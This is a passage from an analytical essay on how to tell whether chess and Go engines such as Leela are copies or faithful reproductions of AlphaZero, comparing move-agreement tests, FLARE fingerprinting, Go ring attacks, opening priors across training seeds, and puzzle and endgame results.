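The last column makes these scores look more surprising than they are. Hair picked the 37 engines because their moves were not very similar, so the baseline is lower and narrower than it would be for a random group of independent engines. The odds he lists, such as one in 390 billion for seven standard deviations, therefore do not apply. Still, 71% is far above 46%, and Hair presented his data only as circumstantial evidence.

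The test could also miss a connection. Dailey had inferred from Rybka's scores that its author rewrote the program after version 1.0. BB replied that the disassembled evaluation code of version 2.3.2a was still organised much like Fruit's. In Hair's data, that version matched Fruit slightly more often than version 1.0 did. Hair also believed that two other engines, Spark and Bright, shared a lot of code, but they did not choose unusually similar moves.

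Onno is the most relevant case for open reproductions. Its author, Onno Garms, told Hair that he had studied Fruit's source and then written Onno from scratch, with many similar algorithms but none of Fruit's code. If so, Onno was a reproduction that scored like a copy, and a shared design can raise move agreement by 20 points without copying. This may not carry over to neural networks, because a programmer can reproduce hand-written evaluation rules almost exactly after reading them, but nobody can work out a network's weights from a description of its training.

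### The same test without search

Search makes different engines choose more similar moves, which makes a copy test less sensitive. By 2019, engines searched much deeper in a tenth of a second than they had in 2010. Chris Whittington and Ed Schröder therefore limited each engine to depth one, so that it compared the positions one move ahead and did almost no further search.

Whittington and Schröder first used Dailey's positions. To check that the results did not depend on that set, they repeated the test with 160,000 new positions in *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*. They started from a billion positions from human and computer games, balanced the sample across the 1,000 most common combinations of pieces, and took 40,000 positions from each of four phases of the game. Fewer than 0.3% of the new positions had only one legal move. Unlike Dailey, they did not remove the easy positions, so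 their percentages are not directly comparable with his.

The larger test confirmed several unexpected similarities. Crafty's agreement with Fruit jumped between versions 22.1 and 22.2 in all four phases. Komodo's agreement with Stockfish had been falling for years but rose by about 15 points at versions 9 and 10. Fire 7.1 matched Stockfish 7 on between 70% and almost 90% of positions, depending on the phase. Shredder 13's agreement with Stockfish peaked at around version 6 or 7, which gives a rough date for any influence.

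A depth-one test of an AlphaZero-type agent would use the network alone. Anyone can run that test on Leela, but AlphaZero's published moves all come from deep searches.

### Engines that learn from the same data

In 2020, Stockfish and other conventional engines began replacing their hand-written evaluation rules with small neural networks known as NNUE. That November, Laskos ran a version of Dailey's tool with his own positions and reported in *Maybe not the best diversity of strongest chess engines under development* that engines with neural networks now clustered together. As in his test on quiet openings, Stockfish 12 was closer to Leela, at about 66%, than to Stockfish 11, at 56%. It matched Ethereal, an engine by another author, on 55%, so nobody could tell from these scores alone whether Stockfish 11 or Ethereal was its predecessor.

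Shared training data is one reason for such convergence. A contributor to *NNUE training set generation* explained that the latest Stockfish had trained on a mix of Leela's data and its own games. Another, in *NNUE* (2021), wrote that the Stockfish project needed weeks on several powerful machines to produce even half-decent data, so small teams could not approach the top engines without borrowing. Borrowing became so common that Moore, announcing a new engine in *SimpleChess 3.1.0* (2026), presented its lack of outside training data as the main reason to look at it.

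However, Stockfish's networks started training on Leela's data in 2021, after Laskos ran his test, so shared data cannot explain why Stockfish 12 already resembled Leela. Perhaps learned evaluations converge as they become more accurate, whatever data they are trained on. Shared data almost certainly doesn't explain the resemblance between AlphaZero and Leela either, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero's self-play games.

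Programmers disagreed about whether comparing moves still worked. *NNUE Research Project* (2021) takes the view that it does not, and compares the engines' evaluations instead. By this measure, Stockfish 13 was closer to Fat Fritz 2, a commercial engine built on Stockfish's code with a different network, than to Stockfish 12. The root mean square differences were 51 and 60, respectively. The measure also depends on scale. If one network's scores were exactly double another's, the two would appear far apart even though they would rank every move identically.

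In *Simex including NNUE*, jjoshua2 (2021) argued for keeping the old method. Another participant in that thread used 3,600 positions to build a family tree of engines from their move choices. The tree still separated the Fruit family from the Rybka family, but it grouped Stockfish 13, Fat Fritz 2 and five other recent engines into a single family. One of those five was RubiChess, whose author had created his own network.

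In Laskos's data, two different networks running in Leela's program agreed on 77.5% of positions, and one of those networks agreed with itself on 88.2% when given ten times as much time. These figures suggest that an engine closely related to Leela could agree with it on well over 66% of positions. They are not a retraining baseline, because the two networks did not come from the same training code with different seeds.

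However, no single cut-off works for scores obtained with different sets of positions, time limits and networks. In *sim03*, FireFather ran Dailey's tool on newer engines. Leela agreed with Fat Fritz, another network running in Leela's program, on only 55.7% of positions, while Stockfish 13 and Koivisto, a separate engine, agreed on 54.3%.

### FLARE: looking for a weakness that only copies share

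A more targeted copy test creates situations in which a policy makes a characteristic mistake. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) is such a test for agents that play Atari video games. It uses a mask, a fixed pattern of small changes that the tester can add to any image the agent receives. The tester looks for a mask that changes the actions of the original policy (the victim) and its copies, but not those of independently trained policies.

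The search for a mask maximises a loss that favours masks that mislead the victim but not independently trained policies. The first term is large when the mask makes the victim unlikely to choose the action it would have chosen on the clean image. The second term subtracts the average of the same quantity over the independent policies, counting only the images on which they would have acted like the victim. Tekgul and Asokan then discard masks that mislead the victim too rarely or transfer too easily to other policies.

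To test a suspect, a judge lets it play and adds a mask to the images it sees for 40 consecutive time steps. The judge feeds the same altered images to the victim and records how often the two choose the same action. If they agree at least half the time, that mask counts as a vote for "stolen". The judge repeats this with up to ten masks, and the majority vote decides.

Tekgul and Asokan trained six victim policies, one for each combination of two games (*Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*) and three learning algorithms. For each victim, they also trained five independent policies with the same algorithm and network design, 30 in total. They report 100% action agreement on stolen copies and no false positives. Occasionally, one or two masks produced agreement above 50% with an independent policy, but these were always too few to win the vote.

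The absence of false positives means less for the five policies that share the victim's algorithm, because the search for masks used those policies and selected masks that did not affect them. The policies left out of the search all used other algorithms. A new training run with the victim's algorithm would have been a harder test and the most relevant one for judging a reproduction.

A thief can sometimes defeat the test, so a negative result does not prove that an agent is independent. In *Pong*, copies trained for 200 more episodes still agreed with the victim on 88% to 94% of actions. But when the thief used a method that makes policies resistant to such masks, one copy agreed on only 4% and got no votes, with no loss in score.

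### Why a faithful reproduction should fail a copy test

FLARE's independent policies are a small-scale model of the best reproduction one could expect. They had the same design, algorithm and game as the victim, yet FLARE still distinguished them from it. Low FLARE agreement between AlphaZero and Leela would therefore only confirm that Leela is not a copy. It would not count against Leela's fidelity, because a second AlphaZero trained with DeepMind's own code should also show low agreement with the first.

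By contrast, Onno's score suggests that in move-agreement tests such as Dailey's, a similar design can be enough to raise suspicion. A high score for an open reproduction would be consistent with fidelity, but shared design, shared data and strong play can also raise the score.

Outsiders cannot run these tests on a closed original. Dailey's tool submits chosen positions to both engines, and FLARE needs the victim both to create the masks and to check the suspect's actions. In newer methods for neural networks in general, the model's owner still creates the test. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), the owner stores a set of specially altered inputs with the protected model's answers, then gives the inputs to a suspect model and counts matching answers. *LiteGuard* (2026) follows the same basic procedure.

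DeepMind could publish AlphaZero's priors and evaluations for a few thousand positions without releasing its weights, and anyone could then compare an open network's outputs with these. To measure fidelity, the positions should be ordinary ones rather than ones designed to expose copies.

### A weakness that independent Go programs share

FLARE looks for mistakes specific to one network, but Go programs also have a mistake in common. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then to surround the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. The adversary otherwise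 plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

Wang and colleagues then ran the same adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried it on a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Both teams also retrained the adversary against new opponents.

| Go program | Positions searched per move | Adversary | Adversary's wins |
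|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Original | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | Original | 6.1% (8 of 132) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | Original | 3.5% (5 of 142) |
| Transformer program | 512 | Original | 2.5% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | Retrained | 78% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 32 | Original | 0% (0 of 50) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |

The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo understate how far these programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary's search models every opponent as KataGo, so it often mispredicts other programs' moves, whereas human players can adapt to them. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero while they searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. In the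 forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer reported that he had found the weakness in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021.

FineArt is a closed program owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy, another closed program, as vulnerable to the attack. A weakness studied in an open program has therefore turned up in closed ones, as Wang and colleagues had suggested it could. However, this is a transfer of behaviour, which people confirmed by playing against the closed programs or testing them on positions.

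The last two rows of the table show why an adversary's win rate is a poor measure of whether two engines are related. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training in December 2022, the original adversary stopped winning. By that measure, the new KataGo looks less like the old KataGo than Leela Zero does. Yet with more training, the adversary won almost half its games against the new version by using a slightly different ring. Even within a single training run, an attack on an early KataGo network did not work well on later ones. The networks share a general weakness, but the exact moves that exploit it differ from one network to another.

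*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* explains the success of ring attacks by combining two causes. Convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, which can go wrong when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are also so rare in self-play that a simple rule works more than 99.9% of the time. The transformer program had trained only on its own games and still lost to ring attacks, which suggests that convolution is not a necessary cause. The rarity of looped groups in self-play remains a plausible one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the likely source is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. Separating the two would require a superhuman Go program that learned in a very different way, and the leading open ones all follow AlphaZero's basic method.

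Shared mistakes, such as falling for the ring attack or missing a mate that a conventional chess engine finds at once, are better evidence of a common design than shared good moves. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack, so the difficulty of Go does not explain why several superhuman programs fall for it. However, networks that share this mistake may not compute alike. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in KataGo's 26th layer that responded very differently when a single stone broke the ring, but Leela Zero could misjudge the same position through a different computation.

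Wang and colleagues report that a DeepMind team trained an adversary against the company's own replica of AlphaZero for Go. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search, and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions per move. Outsiders do not know whether the adversary won by surrounding rings of stones.

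## Opening preferences

Opening preferences seem easy to compare because every chess game begins from the same position, the common sequences of first moves have names, and anyone with a database of games can count how often an agent plays each one. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* compares human and engine opening books (stored lists of recommended moves) in this way. The books overlapped by just over 0.60 on average, and differed mostly in the less popular moves.

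When DeepMind trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random seed, the four networks did not prefer the same openings. This weakens the argument of drmrboss, a Leela user on chess.com, who reasoned in *Opening Choice by Leela* that AlphaZero's openings should be "extremely similar" to those of Leela's T40 run because the two had similar training.

### What distorts the counts

AlphaZero did not choose all the openings it played. In *Alphazero news*, a forum member posted one of its published losses, a French Defence that Stockfish won in 22 moves. An opening book had supplied the first eight moves for both sides, so a simple count of openings would wrongly credit AlphaZero with choosing the French. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues started 100 games against Stockfish from each of 12 popular human openings. The starting position for the Ruy Lopez already included Black's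 third move, so those games cannot show whether AlphaZero would have chosen it.

Even when AlphaZero chooses freely, how often it plays each opening depends on how much randomness its operators add. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes it as approximately deterministic for a given amount of search, so without added randomness it would play much the same opening every time. To get varied games, the researchers chose the first 20 half-moves at random, favouring moves that the search had visited more often.

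DeepMind did something similar in some of the games against Stockfish. Matthew Lai explained in *Alphazero news* that AlphaZero sampled its moves for the first 30 half-moves, but only from those within 0.01 of the best move's value on a scale from 0 to 1. He confirmed that the probability of a move with N visits was proportional to exp(N/10). If N is the raw visit count, a lead of 100 visits makes a move about 22,000 times as likely, so sampling would almost never change the choice after a long search. AlphaGo Zero used a different formula, which with the same setting would make the probability proportional to N^(1/10). A move with a tenth of the favourite's visits would then be 79% as likely to be chosen. The openings in these games therefore show AlphaZero's preferences if DeepMind used the first formula, but little more than which moves passed the 0.01 cut-off if it used the second.

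The preprint's opening frequencies come from training games, in which AlphaZero searched only 800 positions per move and sampled its early moves. Random noise also made up a quarter of the prior at the start of each search. White has 20 legal first moves, so the noise contributed an average of 1.25 percentage points to each move's prior, regardless of the move's quality.

The amount of search also affects how an agent plays. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero is about 1,000 rating points weaker when it picks moves from its policy network alone, without search. Two opening counts may therefore differ only because the agents had different search budgets.

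### Four runs of AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, avoided most of these problems by examining the network's prior directly. They trained AlphaZero from different seeds for one million steps each, slightly longer than the original run, and compared the priors in the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Black's two main replies are 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, and 3...a6.

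| Training run | Berlin (3...Nf6) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Four runs make six pairs, and only two of the pairs share a favourite reply: runs 1 and 4, and runs 2 and 3. The total variation distance between runs 1 and 2 is

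½ × (87.3 + 87.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 87.4 points

or about 0.87 on the scale from 0 to 1. Between runs 1 and 4 it is only about 0.03. The average over all six pairs is 0.58. (These are minimum values, because the last column combines several moves.)

A tester who required two networks to have the same favourite reply would therefore reject four of the six pairs, although all the networks are AlphaZero. Two agreeing pairs out of six is the lowest agreement possible among four runs when only two replies compete. If each new run has a probability q of settling on the Berlin, two runs agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below one half. In the long run, pairs of AlphaZero networks would fail this test at most half the time, but a failure rate of one half would still be far too high for the test to be useful.

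The distance between AlphaZero and Leela in the position from *Game Changer* was at least 0.37, well below the distance in four of these six pairs. But the Ruy Lopez figures are not a general baseline for how much retraining changes move preferences, because McGrath and colleagues chose this opening as an example of the many in which the preferred move changed between runs. They do not report how often the runs agreed overall.

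A proper baseline would average the distance between runs over many positions, including those where every run prefers the same move. The study's preprint (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) plots the priors of four runs in a few more positions, including the French Defence and a line of the Caro-Kann, but these are still too few for a reliable average.

### Why chance can decide between two openings

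Many players today consider the Berlin and 3...a6 equally good, though the Berlin was long considered slightly worse. Every run gave one of these replies at least 85% of the probability, although we might expect a roughly even split if neither scores better in self-play.

AlphaZero's training loop could produce this pattern. When two moves have the same average value, the search formula divides the visits roughly in proportion to their priors. Training then moves the priors towards the visit counts. If random variation leads a network to favour the Berlin, nothing in this loop restores an even split. The network will also see more positions from the Berlin and may learn to play them better, which would raise the move's value. The preferences formed early, which fits this explanation. One run adopted the Berlin after around 100,000 of its million steps.

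If this is right, opening preferences can reveal little about an agent's design. The choice between equally good moves may be due to chance, and any strong engine is likely to choose a move that is clearly better.

Players can prefer different openings even when they share the same weights. Zahavy and colleagues trained a single network to act as a team of players, with an extra input specifying which player to act as. They rewarded most of the players for reaching different positions from the others. The players then preferred different moves in common openings.

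### What stays the same across runs

The Ruy Lopez runs all give most of the probability to the same two replies, the Berlin and 3...a6, which together get 94.7%, 94.8%, 93.5% and 93.5%. The large differences between the runs are in how this probability is split between the two replies, so those differences disappear if a tester counts the two as one.

The runs also spread their probability about equally widely over White's first moves. The usual measure of this is entropy:

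H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Before training, the 20 possible first moves are about equally likely, so the entropy of the first move is about 4.32 bits. After a million steps, three of the runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven or eight moves. In recorded human games, by contrast, first-move entropy rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone played 1.e4, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

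Entropy is stable partly because it does not depend on which moves get the probability. In the Ruy Lopez, runs 1 and 3 have entropies of 0.63 and 0.66 bits (counting all other moves as one move), but their most likely replies differ. Entropy does depend on the training settings. McGrath and colleagues attribute some of the probability on weak first moves to noise and sampling in the training games. An open network trained with more noise could have a higher entropy for that reason alone.

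AlphaZero learned its openings in a clear order:

1. It learned roughly what each piece is worth, mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Its opening prior stayed close to uniform until about step 25,000.
2. It adopted 1.e4 and 1.d4 as good first moves within about 30,000 steps. The main change for 1.e4 took only 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training.
3. In the same period, four replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rose from 20% of the prior to 80%. After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favoured both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4.
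4. It refined these preferences over hundreds of thousands of further steps, and late in training it moved towards 1.d4.

McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into the late shift towards 1.d4, because the training games were fast and partly random. The step numbers also depend on how often AlphaZero's self-play programs loaded a new network, which was every 1,000 steps. An open reproduction could therefore learn in the same order as AlphaZero but at different steps.

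### Leela's openings

Leela's volunteers have written a lot about its openings, mostly in forum posts and informal surveys. Erdmundr, a member of the free chess site Lichess, has posted surveys of the T40, T50, T51 and T60 training runs. These runs differed in more than their random seeds, so they cannot serve as a retraining baseline. The most specific figures come from drmrboss, who reported the opening choices of T60 networks. The comparison below covers only the features that were fairly stable across AlphaZero's runs.

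| Feature | AlphaZero | Leela T60 |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 1.d4 and 1.e4 adopted early, 1.d4 favoured late | 1.d4, then 1.Nf3 and 1.e4 |
| Entropy of the first move | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | At least 2.4 bits |
| Reply to 1.e4 | Mostly 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 or 1...e6 | 1...e5 |
| Reply to the Ruy Lopez | Berlin or 3...a6 | Berlin |

The entropy figure for Leela comes from one T60 network, which gave 1.d4 a prior of 19%. If no other move had a higher prior, the entropy must be at least log₂(1/0.19), or 2.4 bits. The same network gave a prior of 1% to 1.g4, a very poor move that no strong player would choose.

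Leela matches AlphaZero in every row, but this is weak evidence of a special resemblance because Stockfish would match in some of them too. Nay Lin Tun, in *Ruy Lopez Berlin as the best defense against 1.e4*, called the Berlin the "pet choice" of Leela and AlphaZero, but found that Stockfish with a neural network also chose it after a minute's analysis. AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin also depends on the training seed. Tomašev and colleagues found a strong preference for it in the network they trained, but two of McGrath's four runs preferred 3...a6.

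Stockfish shares another of AlphaZero's openings. Matthew Sadler's *Stockfish's Opening Repertoire* notes that against 1.d4 Stockfish chooses the Ragozin, a defence he describes as AlphaZero's favourite.

Differences are just as hard to interpret. In Albert Silver's 2018 thread *Graphs of evolution of Leela's openings*, one participant observed that AlphaZero had never favoured the Sicilian Defence (1...c5) during training, whereas Leela had played it for a long time. This compares one training run of each system. In McGrath's study, AlphaZero assigned most of its probability to four replies to 1.e4, including the Sicilian, so the difference could have the same cause as the split over the Ruy Lopez.

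A better comparison is possible, because McGrath and colleagues put AlphaZero's move priors for a selected set of positions online. Outsiders could run Leela on the same positions and compare its priors, though no one appears to have published the result. They would need to use many positions, because any engine that strongly prefers the Berlin would be close to AlphaZero after 3.Bb5, whatever its design. If a Leela network gave the Berlin 90%, 3...a6 4% and 3...Bc5 1%, its average distance from the four AlphaZero runs would be about 0.43, less than the average of 0.58 between the runs themselves.

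## Puzzle scores and playing strength

AlphaZero networks trained from different seeds prefer different openings, but their strength varies much less. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that all independent training runs reached a similar level. With the same search budget, a faithful reproduction should therefore be about as strong as AlphaZero and solve about as many chess puzzles, but an unrelated agent could also match AlphaZero on both measures.

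Outsiders cannot give AlphaZero new puzzles. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested AlphaZero and a Leela network on the same new puzzles. This is the fullest published side-by-side test of the two systems.

### AlphaZero and Leela on the same 10,000 puzzles

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests how well a transformer plays after learning to predict Stockfish's evaluations. For comparison, it also tests AlphaZero and Leela's T82 network in three modes. In policy-only mode, an agent plays the move with the highest prior. In value-only mode, it plays the move with the best evaluation one move ahead. In search mode, it plays the most visited move after 400 visits.

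In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) estimate that a position has about 20 legal moves on average, so value-only mode needs about 20 times as much computation as policy-only mode.

The puzzles came from the chess site Lichess and had difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. An agent solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution. To measure playing strength, Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of agents. The agents chose their first five moves partly at random so that they would not repeat the same game.

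| Mode | AlphaZero, puzzles solved | Leela T82, puzzles solved | AlphaZero, Elo | Leela T82, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 56.1% | 88.6% | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value only | 82.0% | 95.9% | 1992 | 2418 |
| Search, 400 visits | 95.6% | 99.6% | 2470 | 2858 |

The Elo system converts a rating lead D into an expected score E, with a draw counting as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Leela's policy-only lead of 515 points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−515/400)), or about 95%. The leads in the other two modes, 426 and 388 points, correspond to expected scores of 92% and 90%.

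These differences are large, but T82 is a successor to AlphaZero's design, not a reproduction of it. The AlphaZero network had 27.6 million parameters. T82 has 109 million, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which also reports signs of look-ahead to future moves inside the network.

Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional, while Sandmann and colleagues describe it as a 15-layer transformer. The convolutional label is probably a slip. Ruoss and colleagues had only partial information about T82's architecture, and elsewhere they call a later Leela design "another transformer-based" one. A reader who takes the label literally might conclude that the two agents had the same type of network and that training alone explains the gap.

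The AlphaZero network in the test dates from 2020, so it may not be the one that played the published games. In the first version of the paper, it solved 61.0% of the puzzles in policy-only mode, almost five points more than in the later version, although its scores in the other two modes barely changed. A fixed network without search always gives the same answer to the same input, so the two tests must have differed in the network, the puzzles or how the researchers presented the puzzles.

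### Why search narrows the gap in puzzle scores

Leela's lead in puzzles solved falls from 32.5 percentage points in policy-only mode to 13.9 in value-only mode and 4.0 with search. Its rating lead falls much less, from 515 to 388 points.

Part of the reason is that no agent can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Most puzzles also have a short forced solution, which even a small search can find when the network ranks the wrong move first. Leela's search found the queen sacrifice that its prior had underrated. AlphaZero's network made more such mistakes than Leela's, so search had more to correct.

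The number of failures gives a different impression:

| Mode | AlphaZero, puzzles missed | Leela T82, puzzles missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 4,390 | 1,140 | 3.9 |
| Value only | 1,800 | 410 | 4.4 |
| Search, 400 visits | 440 | 40 | 11 |

By this measure the gap grows with search. A tester who compares only the percentages with search, 95.6% and 99.6%, could easily think the two agents are similar, although one fails 11 times as often.

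The rule that every move must be correct has the opposite effect on the policy-only scores, making small differences look larger. Suppose every puzzle took three moves and an agent had the same independent chance of finding each correct move. AlphaZero's 56.1% would then correspond to 82% per move and Leela's 88.6% to 96%. The gap per move would be 14 points, less than half the gap per puzzle.

### A Leela network closer to AlphaZero

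A few months earlier, for Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), a project member who posts as lepned had tested several Leela networks on Lichess puzzles in value-only mode. AlphaZero was about as accurate as T30, which lepned describes as having the same architecture.

T30 is a much better choice than T82 for judging how faithful a reproduction can be. In a forum post from the time, *Smallnet (128x10) run1 progresses remarkably well*, jkiliani wrote that T30 and all earlier runs used ordinary residual networks, and that the project was only then testing the extra layers that later networks have.

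The result is imprecise, however. lepned used 1,000 puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800, and read AlphaZero's scores off a chart in the first version of the DeepMind paper. At 50% accuracy, 1,000 puzzles give a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points. If the puzzles were split evenly into three difficulty bands, the interval for each band would be more than ±5 points, not counting any error in reading the chart.

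The two agents may also have faced different puzzles and scoring rules. lepned accepted any move that gave checkmate, while Ruoss and colleagues describe requiring an exact match with the stored solution. If they applied that rule literally, T30 had a slightly easier test.

The name "T30" covers more than one training recipe. In *How will test40 differ from test30?*, a thread Eromenko started in 2019, a participant called John D recalled that the run had been very experimental and that major parameters had changed along the way. Networks with the same architecture can also differ in puzzle score. According to lepned, two other Leela networks, T2 and T80, shared an architecture, but reinforcement learning had made T80's policy considerably better at the hardest puzzles.

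The 10,000 puzzles are public, so anyone could now do a much better test by running T30 on them in all three modes and comparing its scores with AlphaZero's 56.1%, 82.0% and 95.6%. A network is less likely to match all three scores by accident than to match one.

### Equal scores with different errors

Suppose T30 solved exactly 82% of the 10,000 puzzles in value-only mode, as AlphaZero did. Each would fail on 18%, so the share solved by both could range from 64%, if they never failed on the same puzzle, to 82%, if they failed on exactly the same ones. If their failures were independent, both would solve 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%.

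Kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance, distinguishes these cases. Agreement here means that the agents have the same outcome on a puzzle, which would happen 70.48% of the time by chance (0.82² + 0.18²).

| Both solve | Both fail | Same outcome | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0% | 64% | −0.22 |
| 67.24% | 3.24% | 70.48% | 0 |
| 73% | 9% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 82% | 18% | 100% | 1 |

In all four rows, the two agents have identical scores. Ruoss and colleagues report totals and scores by difficulty, but these cannot show which row applies to AlphaZero and Leela.

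A kappa above 0 would not establish a special resemblance, because some puzzles are hard for everyone. Suppose half the puzzles are easy, with a 98% chance of success for each agent, and half are hard, with a 66% chance. Each agent still solves 82% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both agents fail on

½ × (0.02² + 0.34²) = 5.8%

of the puzzles, compared with 3.24% if all were equally hard. That is 580 shared failures instead of 324, and difficulty accounts for all the extra ones. A tester therefore needs an unrelated engine with the same score as a control, and should compare failures within narrow bands of difficulty.

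Sorting puzzles by type also helps, because two agents with the same total could have quite different scores on individual types. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested a newer Leela transformer without search on separate sets of mate-in-one to mate-in-five puzzles.

A puzzle score also doesn't show which wrong move an agent played. If AlphaZero and Leela both fail by capturing the same poisoned pawn, that is better evidence of similarity than two unrelated blunders. A useful record would list the first wrong move for every failure.

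Two agents that work differently can have puzzle scores and ratings so similar that they might be mistaken for versions of one agent. AlphaZero, a convolutional network with a tree search of 400 visits, solved 95.6% of the puzzles and had a rating of 2470. T82 in value-only mode, a transformer looking one move ahead, solved 95.9% and had a rating of 2418.

### Endgame positions with known answers

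Puzzle solutions usually come from an engine, but exact answers exist for endgames with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Endgame tablebases are databases that give the result of every such position, assuming perfect play by both sides, so a tester can identify every move that throws away a win or a draw.

Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two Leela networks from the T60 run in all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces. One network was strong and the other had received only 60 updates since its random start. The results for queen against rook, with 1,579,833 positions, are typical:

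| Network | Mistakes, policy only | Mistakes, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 141,104 | 3,750 |
| Strong | 4,011 | 46 |

The strong network's policy made a mistake in about 0.25% of the positions. If a second network made 4,011 mistakes at random among the same positions, we would expect only about ten to coincide with the first network's. A larger overlap would be informative, but as with the puzzles, mistakes are not random. Haque and colleagues found higher error rates at the lengths of win that occur least often in the tablebase, so two networks that trained on self-play might make many of the same mistakes without any closer relationship.

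The amount of search at which an agent switches moves could be an even more sensitive test. In one pawn ending, Leela's prior gave 35.6% to the winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. The value head rated the king move higher, so the search chose it at every budget in Haque and colleagues' main tests, up to 1,600 visits. Leela played the winning move from 2,700 visits on. Another strong agent would eventually find the same move, but it probably would not make the same mistake over the same range of visits.

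*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, extended the comparison to Stockfish and to some five-piece endgames. Leela used no search, and Stockfish, which has no policy head, presumably used almost none. The engines had similar error rates in won positions, 1.47% for Stockfish and 1.32% for Leela, but they made their errors in different places.

| Won positions | Stockfish errors | Leela errors |
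|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook against pawn | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| All endgames tested | 1.47% | 1.32% |

Stockfish failed seven times as often as Leela with rook against rook, while Leela failed more than four times as often with queen and rook against pawn. Sadmine and colleagues also separated the four-piece positions that only Stockfish misplayed from those that only Leela misplayed, which is the right way to compare two agents, but they used the groups to measure how serious the mistakes were and did not calculate the overlap. They set both engines to a nominal rating of 2850, which does not guarantee equal strength in endgames. When they retested four groups of positions with up to 400 nodes of search, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them narrowed.

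Outsiders can apply part of this method to AlphaZero. They could take every position with seven or fewer pieces in its published games, check whether AlphaZero's move preserved the result, and then see which move Leela plays. There may be few such positions, and most strong engines will play most of them correctly, so the test would probably yield only a handful of mistakes, each worth examining closely.

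### Blind spots

A general puzzle set contains few positions that separate one kind of engine from another. Testers could choose positions that do, such as the forced mate in five that Leela missed after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis report that Leela's network gave the mating move a prior of 16.5%, the second highest, and that its value head estimated a 63.5% chance of winning after that move. The search must therefore have considered the move but still failed to find the mate.

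Zhou and Riis also built a chess position that imitates Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps and the winning move depends on an exact count. Leela's prior gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value head evaluated both moves correctly, and the search switched to the winning move after examining a few positions.

They connect such failures to two kinds of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the starting position, perhaps by steering the game into positions it plays well, and match results mostly measure this ability. An "expert" finds the best move in any legal position, which constructed positions test. Two equally strong champions could have quite different weaknesses.

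In other positions, the neural network is right and the conventional engine is wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break, from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Their largest transformer gave the only drawing move a prior of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as easily winning for the stronger side.

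In another of their positions, the network assigns a prior of 37% to a pawn advance that traps a rook. If the tester removes one enemy pawn so that the trap no longer works, the prior falls to about 5%. A pair of positions like this tests whether the agent's choice depends on what makes the move good, which a single correct answer cannot show.

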